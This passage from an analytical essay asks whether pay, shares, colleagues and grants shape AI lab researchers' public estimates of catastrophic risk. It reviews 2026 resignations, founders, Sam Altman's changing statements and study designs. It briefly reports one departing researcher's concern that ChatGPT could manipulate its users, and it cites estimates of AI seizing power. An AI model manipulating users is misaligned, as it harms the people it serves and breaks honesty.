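Their effect on a difference-in-differences estimate is less obvious, because the estimate compares changes in views, not final views. If a leaver's p(doom) goes from 10% to 25% while that of a colleague who stays goes from 10% to 22%, the estimated effect of leaving is only 15 − 12 = 3 points. But if the colleague had been saying 22% all along, the estimate is 15 − 0 = 15 points, even though their final views are just as close. An investigator would therefore need earlier statements from Hubinger and Marks as well as from Coxon. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, which sounds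 like a belief he had held for some time.

Hubinger and Marks were responding to the resignation, which may have prompted them to say things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. In that case, Coxon's move changed the claims of the people an investigator would compare him with. Suppose 5 of the colleague's 12 points came from this. Without the resignation, the colleague would have risen by 7 points, so the effect on the leaver is 15 − 7 = 8 points and the simple estimate of 3 is much too low. Lichtenberg discusses a related idea, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim becomes more plausible to people because it keeps being repeated. A post with 169 million views could affect stayers at every lab, so comparing the leaver with employees of another company would not solve the problem.

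Coxon's post could not have prompted statements that stayers made before it. Hours before the post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). His remark is unusually useful because he reports a change in his own view and did not change jobs. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) mentions a weekend of worried blog posts from OpenAI just before the resignation, including one by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some stayers were evidently growing more alarmed, or at least more outspoken, before Coxon said anything.

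The July letter is an even earlier record of its signatories' views. They included Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, and by September Nolan put their number at more than 1,300. An investigator could match employees who signed in July and then resigned with signatories in similar jobs at the same lab who did not resign. Both groups had taken the same public position before anyone moved. This would be better than comparing leavers with all their former colleagues, but it would not remove selection, since people with very different levels of alarm signed.

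Coxon and those who stayed differed most in how they judged the companies and which policies they wanted. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But in his essay on slowing down, published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (as quoted by paddo), whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. People with very different stakes in Anthropic agreed that AI might kill everyone but disagreed about whether the company should carry on. Their jobs may have influenced those opinions, but people who trust a company are also more likely to stay there.

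Employees who speak out and stay are not typical either. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that top researchers have enormous leverage over their employers because they are so scarce, with pay packages that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. A junior engineer might feel less free to post about extinction.

Departures also change the group that remains. Suppose that in a safety team of 30, 14 people put the risk at 30% and 16 put it at 10%. If the worried 14 leave, the team's average falls from about 19% to 10% without anyone changing their mind. Following individuals avoids that error but leaves a subtler one. If people whose alarm is rising tend to resign, those who stay will mostly be people whose alarm is steady. Comparing leavers with them will then understate how much the leavers' views would have changed anyway, so leaving will seem to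 have a larger effect than it does.

### Other resignations in 2026

Coxon's resignation was one of many that year, but several of the best-known people who left were not mainly making claims about the probability of extinction. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he did not say why he was leaving, though he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) says the letter cited interconnected crises. A rater could record that Sharma was worried, but not how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was.

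Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. KIVI's *AI safety shake-up* reports that her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". The essay judged the company's conduct, focusing on advertising in ChatGPT and the chatbot's potential to manipulate its users.

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in September, did talk about catastrophe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Chughtai feared AI progress was outrunning research on aligning it with human intentions, and that Engels thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Their resignations became news about a week after Coxon's. His example may have encouraged them to speak, or journalists may have given them more attention because of him. Either way, an investigator should not count the three departures as fully independent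 observations.

In October, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led its safety transparency work and, according to 不懂经, was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier model releases. He argued in the Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He criticized a culture of rushing from one release to the next and fixing problems after they appear.

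New York magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest that this emphasis on conduct may be common. The eight left in different years and for different reasons, including military work and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. According to 不懂经's summary, they knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them. The later change was in their trust in the companies and their leaders.

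If that is right, an event study might find no change in such people's p(doom), but would find a large change in their judgements of their employers that began well before they left. Someone can join a lab believing that AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and that this lab will behave better than the others, then lose faith in the lab without changing the 20% estimate. The evidence for this is weak, however, because all eight were describing their earlier beliefs from memory, and it is more flattering to have known the risks from the start than to have overlooked them. The magazine also didn't interview a comparable group who still trusted their employers.

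### Shaya Zarkesh's account of his own reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh described a change in his opinion of his own thinking, whereas most leavers describe a change in their opinion of AI or of a company. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that he already had doubts while he worked there, but adds, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

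Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that its competitors would be less careful, so its staff have a reason to think badly of those competitors. Zarkesh argues that this bias, which has little to do with salary, is especially strong in people who see themselves as altruists. If OpenAI turned out to be more responsible than they had assumed, they would have to consider whether their own work had made the world worse.

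Zarkesh's letter is informative because outsiders cannot observe motivated reasoning directly, and because he was admitting a fault of his own as well as criticising a former employer. He also published it three months after leaving, which makes it a better "after" measurement than a letter written on the last day. Other former employees noticed something similar. Coxon told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which could help to justify pushing ahead, and Jeff Wu said that Anthropic cast its competitors as villains.

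The testimony is still not decisive. Someone who misjudged why they held their old opinion can also misjudge why they hold their new one. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people who work on AI safety and journalists, all of whom have their own biases. Anyone who has given up a good job also has a reason to conclude that they were right to leave. The facts were changing too. He writes that Anthropic's competitors had come to share many of its concerns, which would be a good reason to think better of them even if he had stayed. Finally, someone who left a lab and still found their old reasoning sound would have little reason to publish a letter about it.

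An investigator could test his explanation by asking Anthropic's staff and informed outsiders to rate how responsibly OpenAI and Google DeepMind behave. If Zarkesh is right, the staff should give lower ratings than the outsiders, and the ratings of staff who leave, even those who join neither competitor, should move towards the outsiders' after they go. If the leavers' ratings had already moved before they decided to go, selection would be the better explanation.

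### Departures that researchers did not choose

Layoffs, team closures and acquisitions are better experiments than resignations because the researchers do not choose the timing. Such an event avoids selection completely only if the researchers did not choose to leave and the company did not choose them because of their views or anything closely connected with them. Ideally, the event would also reveal nothing new about AI or the company. Real cases meet these conditions only in part.

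Dismissals of individuals are the least promising natural experiments. OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. They did not choose the timing, but they allege that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. If the employees are right, their views caused the move, although the company made the decision. Even if OpenAI is right, resentment at being fired could make them judge the company more harshly afterwards.

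Closing a whole team is a better natural experiment because it affects every member, whatever they think. Future Humanism, a blog, reports that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team around the same time as the February resignations. The company had created the team in 2024 to help ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Members did not choose the date, and the closure probably did not depend on any one person's p(doom). But a company may close a team because it dislikes the team's outlook, and members learn something about the company's priorities from the closure. OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence is an even worse case, because the company dissolved it in 2024 just after the team's leaders resigned.

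Team closures have another complication, which is that some members find other jobs in the same company. Those who leave anyway may be the most disillusioned, so comparing them with the rest brings selection back. The remedy is to compare everyone from the closed team with everyone from a similar team that survived, wherever they ended up, and then adjust for how many left:

effect of leaving = extra change in the closed team's claims ÷ extra share of the closed team who left

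Suppose that the closed team's average p(doom) rises by 3 points more than the other team's, and that 60% of the closed team leave, against 10% of the other. The estimated effect of leaving is then 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points, on average, for people who left because of the closure. This assumes that the closure changed people's claims only by making some of them leave. If people who stayed became angry or more worried because of the closure, the estimate would be too high.

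Large layoffs come closest to meeting the conditions. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Managers were cutting across several groups, so a person's opinion about catastrophic risk probably had little to do with whether they lost their job. Most of the people affected, though, had probably never made a public risk claim to compare with their later views. Many could also expect to find work at another AI company, so their financial interest in the industry may not have ended. The layoffs would have been a valuable natural experiment if a survey had already been running, because one started afterwards would have to rely on people's memories of what they used to think.

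Acquisitions could best isolate the financial incentive. A sale can turn employees' shares into cash or shares in a much larger company, while their colleagues, projects and inside knowledge stay the same for a time. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, ordinary staff had not chosen the buyer or the date. But the founders had, and one of them, Shane Legg, was among the few people there who had already spoken publicly about the risk of human extinction.

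## Joining a lab or founding a company: which way does the incentive push?

When a researcher joins a frontier lab, their income starts to depend on its success. To test whether this affects their risk claims, an investigator has to know which claims benefit the lab. People who follow the industry disagree about whether a lab gains when its staff sound calm or when they sound frightened.

### The case that labs reward reassurance

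Companies in most industries would have reasons to reassure people about their products. Investors may avoid a product that could kill its users, governments may restrict it, and employees prefer to think that their work does good. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, checks this argument against what the heads of the largest technology companies say. Elon Musk was the only current leader among them who said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence, though the others should have been eager to say so too if talk of extinction were good for business. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear "overhyped", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

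According to Obsolete, fear of regulation may be the strongest pressure on these executives. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Ten years later, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers.

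One weakness of this argument is that it compares different people at different companies. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had worried about AI for years before they had anything to sell. Huang says he never has, and he may be sincere. An executive's answer can also depend on the question. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. In June he told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI as capable as a person. A rater could easily score these statements as a fall in concern, though they don't quite contradict each other.

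Obsolete also describes changes over time, which are more informative. In October 2024, Dario Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly in response to his reputation for pessimism. Obsolete attributes such changes to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as companies grow, but allows that some leaders may have changed their minds because of how the technology was developing.

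### The case that labs reward alarm

The opposing argument is that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and that the supposed danger is part of the myth. He thinks these men now seem to believe the myth themselves, and he doesn't accuse them all of lying.

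In September 2026 Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman all urged a slowdown in AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asked whether this was hype to attract more investment. Whatever the executives believed, she argued, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does. She noted that the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

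Alarm may also lead to rules that hurt competitors more than the company that proposes them. In a recent example from Zarkesh, OpenAI published figures that labs normally keep secret, showing how well its models predict text. These figures could serve as a common measure for pacing development. Zarkesh calls this an act of good faith, but adds that OpenAI may think a limit based on that measure would suit it better than its rivals. He expects every lab's preferences on regulation to reflect its competitive position to some degree.

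Defenders of the labs can reply that AI companies no longer need frightening stories to raise money. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear attracts investors, though shares fall for many reasons. The labs' opposition to SB 1047 also counts against the claim that they want regulation, but not decisively, because a company could oppose one bill and still want another that it had helped to write.

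Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture regulators, but he still thinks their warnings deserve serious attention. His position is sensible on whether the warnings are true, but it doesn't settle what the companies gain from them.

Both sides may be right about different parts of a risk claim. A lab could benefit from the belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, because it makes the technology sound important, and also from the belief that the lab itself acts responsibly. "This is extremely dangerous, and we are the careful ones" combines the two. An investigator who scored only the overall level of alarm would miss the claim about the lab's conduct.

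### OpenAI's story and Anthropic's

The direction of the incentive may also depend on the lab. According to 不懂经, Jeff Wu said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks while Anthropic emphasised danger. He thought OpenAI justified its position by pointing to the enormous benefits of AI, while Anthropic argued that it had to stay in the race if OpenAI and China were irresponsible. Both positions led to the company building more powerful AI.

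Wu is one former employee of both companies, speaking after he had left them, and his account doesn't show that either company's story changed what anyone believed. But it fits Zarkesh's description of Anthropic, and it suggests that averaging across labs would be a mistake. If joining OpenAI lowered researchers' stated p(doom) by 4 percentage points and joining Anthropic raised it by 4, a study with equal numbers of recruits to each lab would find an average effect of zero, even though every researcher had moved towards their employer's story.

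If investigators wait for the results before deciding what each lab wanted, any result will seem to confirm that money matters. A fall would show that the lab rewards reassurance, and a rise would show that it rewards alarm. They should therefore publish the expected direction for each employer and each component before they look at the data. Predictions based mainly on Wu's and Zarkesh's accounts might look like this:

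| | Probability of catastrophe | Own employer's conduct | Competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins OpenAI | Lower | More favourable | No prediction |
| Joins Anthropic | Higher | More favourable | Less favourable |

Predictions made in advance can fail, so their success is evidence. With five labs, if each group of joiners were equally likely to shift up or down by chance, all five predictions would be correct only once in 32 times. An investigator who chose the predictions after seeing the shifts could match all five every time.

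The predictions also need dates, because a company's interests can change. Wu left OpenAI in 2024. By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were publishing their own warnings, so his account may be a poor guide to what the company wants from people who join it now.

### Gradual change through colleagues

Taking a lab job changes a person's colleagues as well as their pay. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice charity, reports that some of the people it consulted advised against lab jobs, warning that employees may change their minds "not for reasons you would endorse" but because of the people around them. The guide calls a complete reversal unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and adds that colleagues may have good arguments.

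The original version was blunter, reporting some experts' advice to assume that your surroundings always affect you psychologically. 80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who comes to care less about safety just because their colleagues do. It suggested spending time with people outside the lab who share your values, and avoiding financial or psychological situations that would make it hard to leave.

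Jacob Coxon's account of life at Anthropic, given to New York magazine, shows how strong such influence could be. According to 不懂经, he said that employees wrote essays arguing with one another and would readily move to duller, lower-status work if the mission required it. They called themselves "ants". Zarkesh writes that biases are particularly hard to notice when the intelligent, well-meaning people around you share them.

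In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee who holds shares in the company said that the share price accounted for only a tiny part of the pressure on their thinking. They worried more about the influence of their social surroundings, their secure and prestigious job, and their fear of hurting people's feelings. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an effect from money is weak evidence that there is none. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt them.

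Influence from colleagues should begin after a researcher arrives and build up slowly, whereas a response to pay may begin with the job offer. Colleagues' influence should also affect people who own no shares, such as contractors, and pull everyone towards the group's typical view, whichever side they start from.

A simple model makes the last difference clearer. Suppose that each month a newcomer closes 5% of the gap between their own view and their colleagues' average. After n months,

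newcomer's view = colleagues' average + (starting view − colleagues' average) × 0.95ⁿ

If the colleagues' average p(doom) is 25%, a newcomer who starts at 10% will be at about 17% after a year, and one who starts at 40% will be at about 33%. The newcomers' average is still 25%, so an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would be zero, even though their colleagues have influenced them enough to shrink the gap between them from 30 points to about 16. An investigator should therefore report whether newcomers' views converge as well as whether they rise or fall.

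New hires may also come to agree with their colleagues because they see the same unreleased models and internal research. The best way to separate the effect of this shared evidence from that of colleagues' opinions would be to look at topics on which the lab has no special information. If newcomers also converge on the likelihood of a war over Taiwan or the motives of a rival's chief executive, their colleagues' opinions are a more likely cause than internal evidence.

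### Two researchers who joined Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had co-founded, in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported. The main statements on record are:

| Date | Employer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Little sympathy for odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in one scenario |
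| April 2024 | Carnegie | The world would pause AI development if it were up to him; regulation will be necessary |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | About even odds that things go well even if humanity stays reckless; people are taking far more risk than they should |

His concern did not obviously fall after he joined Anthropic. But his first and last statements have different conditions and outcomes, and a range as wide as 10–90% could hide a large change. On policy, he said in 2025 that an AI company unsure whether its model was dangerous should consider what a pause would achieve, for instance whether other companies would follow. That sounds more cautious than his 2024 remark, but the 2025 remark is about what a single company should do and the 2024 one is about what the whole world should do, so he could have held both views all along.

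His financial interest also predates the job, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In the discussion of his announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, one reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause. Karnofsky replied that he had a significant conflict of interest that was not going away, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares. Joining Anthropic gave him new colleagues and information but probably changed his household's wealth fairly little, so his case is a poor test of money's influence. If his views had changed in 2025, his surroundings or what he learned would have been more natural explanations.

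Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He had written one of the best-known estimates of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he broke the danger into six steps, such as whether people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

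65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

This was his probability that AI systems with goals of their own would seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He called the numbers subjective and unstable.

When he announced his move to Anthropic, he put the probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He had already raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022, more than three years before he changed jobs. Comparing only the 5% with the later figure could therefore give the false impression that the prospect of a job at Anthropic had at least doubled his estimate, as Wu's account would predict. The later estimate also had no 2070 deadline, which would tend to make it higher.

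Carlsmith's announcement is a useful baseline because he wrote it between the two jobs and covered all four components. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he supported the right kind of global halt until people understood how to do it. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world but wasn't confident of it, and he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. If colleagues influence him, his worry should fall towards theirs. Wu's account of the company's story suggests it won't.

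He also anticipated the problem. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, and that he would need approval only to write about his work there. He planned to keep in touch with people who held other views and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his colleagues, since he might learn something. That is reasonable, but it means that if his views did shift, outsiders still could not tell why from the shift alone.

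### Founders

Founders gain much larger stakes than people who join a company, but they are even harder to study because they choose what the company does and usually build it around something they already believe.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, before they announced their company, Mechanize, in April 2025. Mechanize aims to automate all work and sells AI developers simulated tasks for training their models, so its founders would lose a great deal from a pause in AI development. In November 2025 they published an essay attacking the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The essay fits their financial interest, but at least one of Barnett's views came before the company. He had argued publicly against an indefinite pause in September 2023, when he was still at Epoch.

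Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, changed his mind about AI risk about two years before he launched LawZero, which works on safer designs for AI, in June 2025. In 2023, while he was a professor in Montreal, he became one of the most prominent people warning of extinction and signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Since LawZero is a nonprofit, he has no shares in it that could lose value if people became frightened. Nonprofits have their own incentives, because many of their donors give out of concern about AI, but those can't explain his earlier change of mind. He had the same employer in 2023 as before, but the technology had changed with the release of ChatGPT.

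Yann LeCun's views seem to have stayed much the same. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He left at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds AI on different principles from today's language models. We can't learn much about the effect of the move from his low estimate of the risk, because an estimate that is already effectively zero can't go lower. A better test is his claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. That claim helps to sell his new company's approach, but he had already made it for years at Meta, against the apparent interest of an employer that was spending billions of dollars on language models.

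Musk also kept warning about AI after his interests changed greatly. His warnings date back to at least 2014, before he helped found OpenAI. Like Bengio, he signed the pause letter in March 2023, and in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. By September 2026 he was running one of the largest AI developers and again calling for a slowdown. His record is evidence against a strong effect if labs reward reassurance, but it shows very little if they reward alarm. A pause in 2023 would have held back OpenAI while xAI was catching up, so self-interest could explain his signature, but so could the concern he had been voicing for nine years.

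None of these founders clearly changed their estimate of the risk because they founded a company. That is only weak evidence against such an effect, since well-known founders tend to have had strong opinions before they started. A study would also need less prominent people, including those who tried to found a company but failed to raise the money.

### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

Altman's statements changed a great deal, but he didn't change employer. Obsolete traces them as far as September 2024, and his testimony to the US Senate fills part of the gap after that:

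| Date | Statement | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | OpenAI does not exist yet |
| June 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime | He is co-founding OpenAI |
| May 2023 | Proposes that a government agency license powerful models; signs a statement on extinction risk | ChatGPT is six months old |
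| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Just before the board briefly removes him |
| September 2024 | An essay on the coming age of AI names disruption to jobs as its one specific downside | OpenAI is raising billions of dollars |
| May 2025 | Tells the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous | The Trump administration opposes strict regulation |
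| September 2026 | Urges a slowdown because of existential risk | His main competitors do the same |

Up to 2025, Altman's record fits well with the view that the incentive pushes towards reassurance. His tone softened as OpenAI acquired customers, investors and influence. But the politics and the technology were changing too. By 2023 he could see that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, which might have sincerely reassured him. Obsolete argues that taking reassurance from this would be a serious mistake, because it is little evidence of whether anyone could control superintelligence. In 2025 he was addressing politicians who wanted to hear about competition with China. One person's record can't separate these explanations, because the incentives, the politics and the technology all changed over the same years.

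The statements also cover different components. The first two are about the probability of catastrophe, while the testimony is about policy. The 2024 essay doesn't mention extinction. A person could make every statement in the table without changing their p(doom).

Altman's support for a slowdown in September 2026 makes it harder to argue that money steadily softened his claims, since OpenAI had far more to lose by then than in 2024. One explanation is that the newest models really worried him. Another is that expressing alarm had become advantageous, perhaps because a shared slowdown would hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone, or because the public had become more frightened. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told the New Yorker his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety. That remark suggests his outlook differs from that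 of safety researchers, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Altman's case also shows a problem with the definition of a stayer. Because he kept his job, a study would naturally put him in the comparison group, although his incentives changed more than those of most people who moved. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, so even a record of shareholdings would have missed the change. His interest lay in the company's success and his own position. Investigators would do better to leave chief executives out of the main comparison and report their records separately.

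### The size of the stake as a dose

If money affects risk claims, more money should usually affect them more. Medical researchers look for the same pattern when they test whether a larger dose of a drug has a larger effect, and call it a dose-response relationship. For a lab employee, a reasonable measure of the dose is:

dose = value of the person's shares in the lab ÷ the person's total wealth

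Suppose two researchers each own $1 million of shares in the same lab. One has $1 million of other wealth and the other has $9 million, so their doses, meaning the fraction of their wealth held in the lab, are 50% and 10%. If a public scare cut the share price by 20%, the first would lose 10% of their wealth and the second 2%.

An investigator could then compare colleagues. Suppose that after two years at a lab, people with 0%, 40% and 80% of their wealth in its shares have lowered their stated p(doom) by 1, 3 and 5 points relative to outsiders. Shares can't explain the 1-point fall among people who own none, which might come from information or colleagues. The rest of the fall grows by 2 points for each extra 40% of wealth in shares, as the incentive explanation predicts. If everyone had lowered their estimate by 3 points regardless of what they owned, shared information or surroundings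 would be the better explanation.

People partly choose how large a financial incentive they have, though, so selection is a problem again. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers change jobs to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing, and that Amodei has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Such people may have worried less about AI to begin with. Seniority also complicates the comparison, because senior staff tend to have both more shares and more access to secret results.

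Changes in a company's value help with this because they change an employee's financial stake without any decision by the employee. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in February 2025. If someone received $1 million of shares then and the company reached $2 trillion, the shares would be worth about $33 million, ignoring any dilution by new shares. A colleague who received $1 million of shares when the company was worth $1 trillion would have $2 million. The two might do the same job and see the same models. An investigator could test whether the early joiner's claims changed more as the company's value rose. Early joiners may hold different views from late ones, but comparing each person's claims with their own earlier claims allows for that.

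Vesting dates are even more useful, because a contract sets them long in advance and nothing about AI has to change that day. Before shares vest, an employee can lose them by resigning or being fired. (Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares this way, as Mills reported.) Afterwards the employee owns them and has less to fear from the employer, but still loses money if the price falls. So if researchers hold back for fear of losing their jobs, they should speak more freely once a large block of shares vests. If they hold back to protect the share price, little should change until they sell. The investigator needs to keep following people who leave soon after vesting, since they may have been waiting to speak.

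A stock-market listing would change many people's stakes at once by letting them sell shares that had been hard to sell, usually after a waiting period. Its effects would be harder to isolate than those of vesting. Companies restrict what staff say around a listing for legal reasons, so a sudden silence might be unrelated to anyone's personal wealth. The workforce may also change. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported in November 2026 that the team behind Anthropic's coding tool had lost three leading members within two weeks, ahead of the company's planned listing. The end of the waiting period would be a better date to study than the listing, because the legal restrictions on speech should have eased by then.

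Plans to give money away make the size of a person's financial incentive harder to measure. Anthropic has matched employees' donations of shares, at three to one for relatively early staff and one to one for later staff, up to a limit. Someone who pledges half their shares to charity halves their personal stake, but they may care about the share price as much as before, or more, if they hope to fund work they consider vital. An investigator should record pledged shares separately and check whether people who have pledged most of their wealth respond to the incentive differently from people who have kept it.

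## Gaining or losing philanthropic funding

Many people who study catastrophic AI risks outside the labs depend on philanthropic grants, and a funder can end their work by declining to renew. But gaining or losing a grant is harder to use in a before-and-after comparison than changing jobs.

For one thing, the money usually goes to an organisation. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shows the range. According to an update by the FTX Future Fund (2022), it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the middle of that year, 76 of them on AI. One gave a single researcher $37,500 for work on AI safety. Another gave $5 million to Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, whose individual employees might have drawn the same salary without it. A reasonable measure of a person's dependence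 on a funder is:

dependence = funder's share of the organisation's budget × organisation's share of the person's income

If a funder supplies 60% of a charity's budget, a full-time researcher there has a 60% dependence on that funder, and an adviser who earns a fifth of their income from the charity has a 12% dependence.

Grants also tend to go to people who already hold the funder's views. The Future Fund received over 1,700 applications in an open call that it hoped would attract founders from outside its usual circles. Most of the promising applications came from people who already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Selection is therefore at least as serious a problem for grants as for resignations.

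Grants run for fixed terms, so grantees can often anticipate the end of their funding. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has said that it tries to give organisations time to plan when it stops supporting them. A study should therefore use the day the grantee learned of the decision, which may be months before the last payment. Even that date may be too late, because a grantee hoping for renewal has a reason to please the funder throughout the grant.

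### Do philanthropic funders reward alarm?

Some people suspect that funders who think AI is dangerous pay researchers to agree with them. The usual reply is that these funders choose people who were already worried. Both explanations predict that grantees will sound more alarmed than other researchers, but they differ on timing, as they do for job changes. If funders reward alarm, researchers should sound more alarmed when they start seeking grants and less alarmed once they stop depending on them, whereas if funders only choose people who were already worried, those people should sound alarmed throughout.

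Two competitions give some evidence about what funders say they want. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, 2022) gave a 15% probability that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through losing control of AI, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35%. In log-odds, the downward move is 0.85 and the upward move is 1.12, so an argument for lower risk needed a slightly smaller shift to win.

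That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the suspicion. But a prize is paid once, and a researcher who convinced the funder that AI was safe might end their colleagues' future grants. Beckstead conceded that entrants could doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem would admit a mistake, and he arranged for a panel of independent forecasters to check some of the judging. The fund collapsed before it could award the prizes, so nobody found out how it would have treated a persuasive sceptic. One reader suspected the opposite bias, commenting that in prestigious philanthropy "a doom-laden outlook just doesn't fit in".

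Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. It published the rules in advance, including the judges' own estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, again assuming such AI by 2070. These ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so an applicant who wanted to please the judges would have had trouble choosing a number. Schukraft (2023) reports that the contest drew 135 entries, and that Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament in which skilled forecasters put the risk well below the specialists' estimates. So at least one large funder has paid for reassuring work. But its ordinary grants are much larger than its prizes, and a funder may welcome challenges to its risk estimate while still avoiding applicants who think the subject is a waste of time.

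### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Several donors to AI safety work have also owned stakes in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, co-founded Facebook, now Meta, which trains large AI models. When Meta's share price fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy said that its available capital had also fallen, but that the shares were a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people assumed. The couple also invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of that stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and the administrators of the bankrupt business sold the stake in 2024.

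These stakes make it harder to predict which claims would please a donor, because people disagree about whether the labs gain from alarm. Some of these donors were worried about AI long before they owned the shares, and may have bought them to gain influence over a lab or to raise money for charity.

If a donor's stake in an AI company influences grantees, the clearest prediction is that they should judge that company's conduct more gently than its competitors' conduct, whatever they think about the probability of catastrophe. An investigator could compare these grantees with grantees of donors who have no such stake. The investigator would need to know the donor's holdings on the date of each grant, because private holdings can change without announcement.

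### Corporate donations and nonprofits' comments

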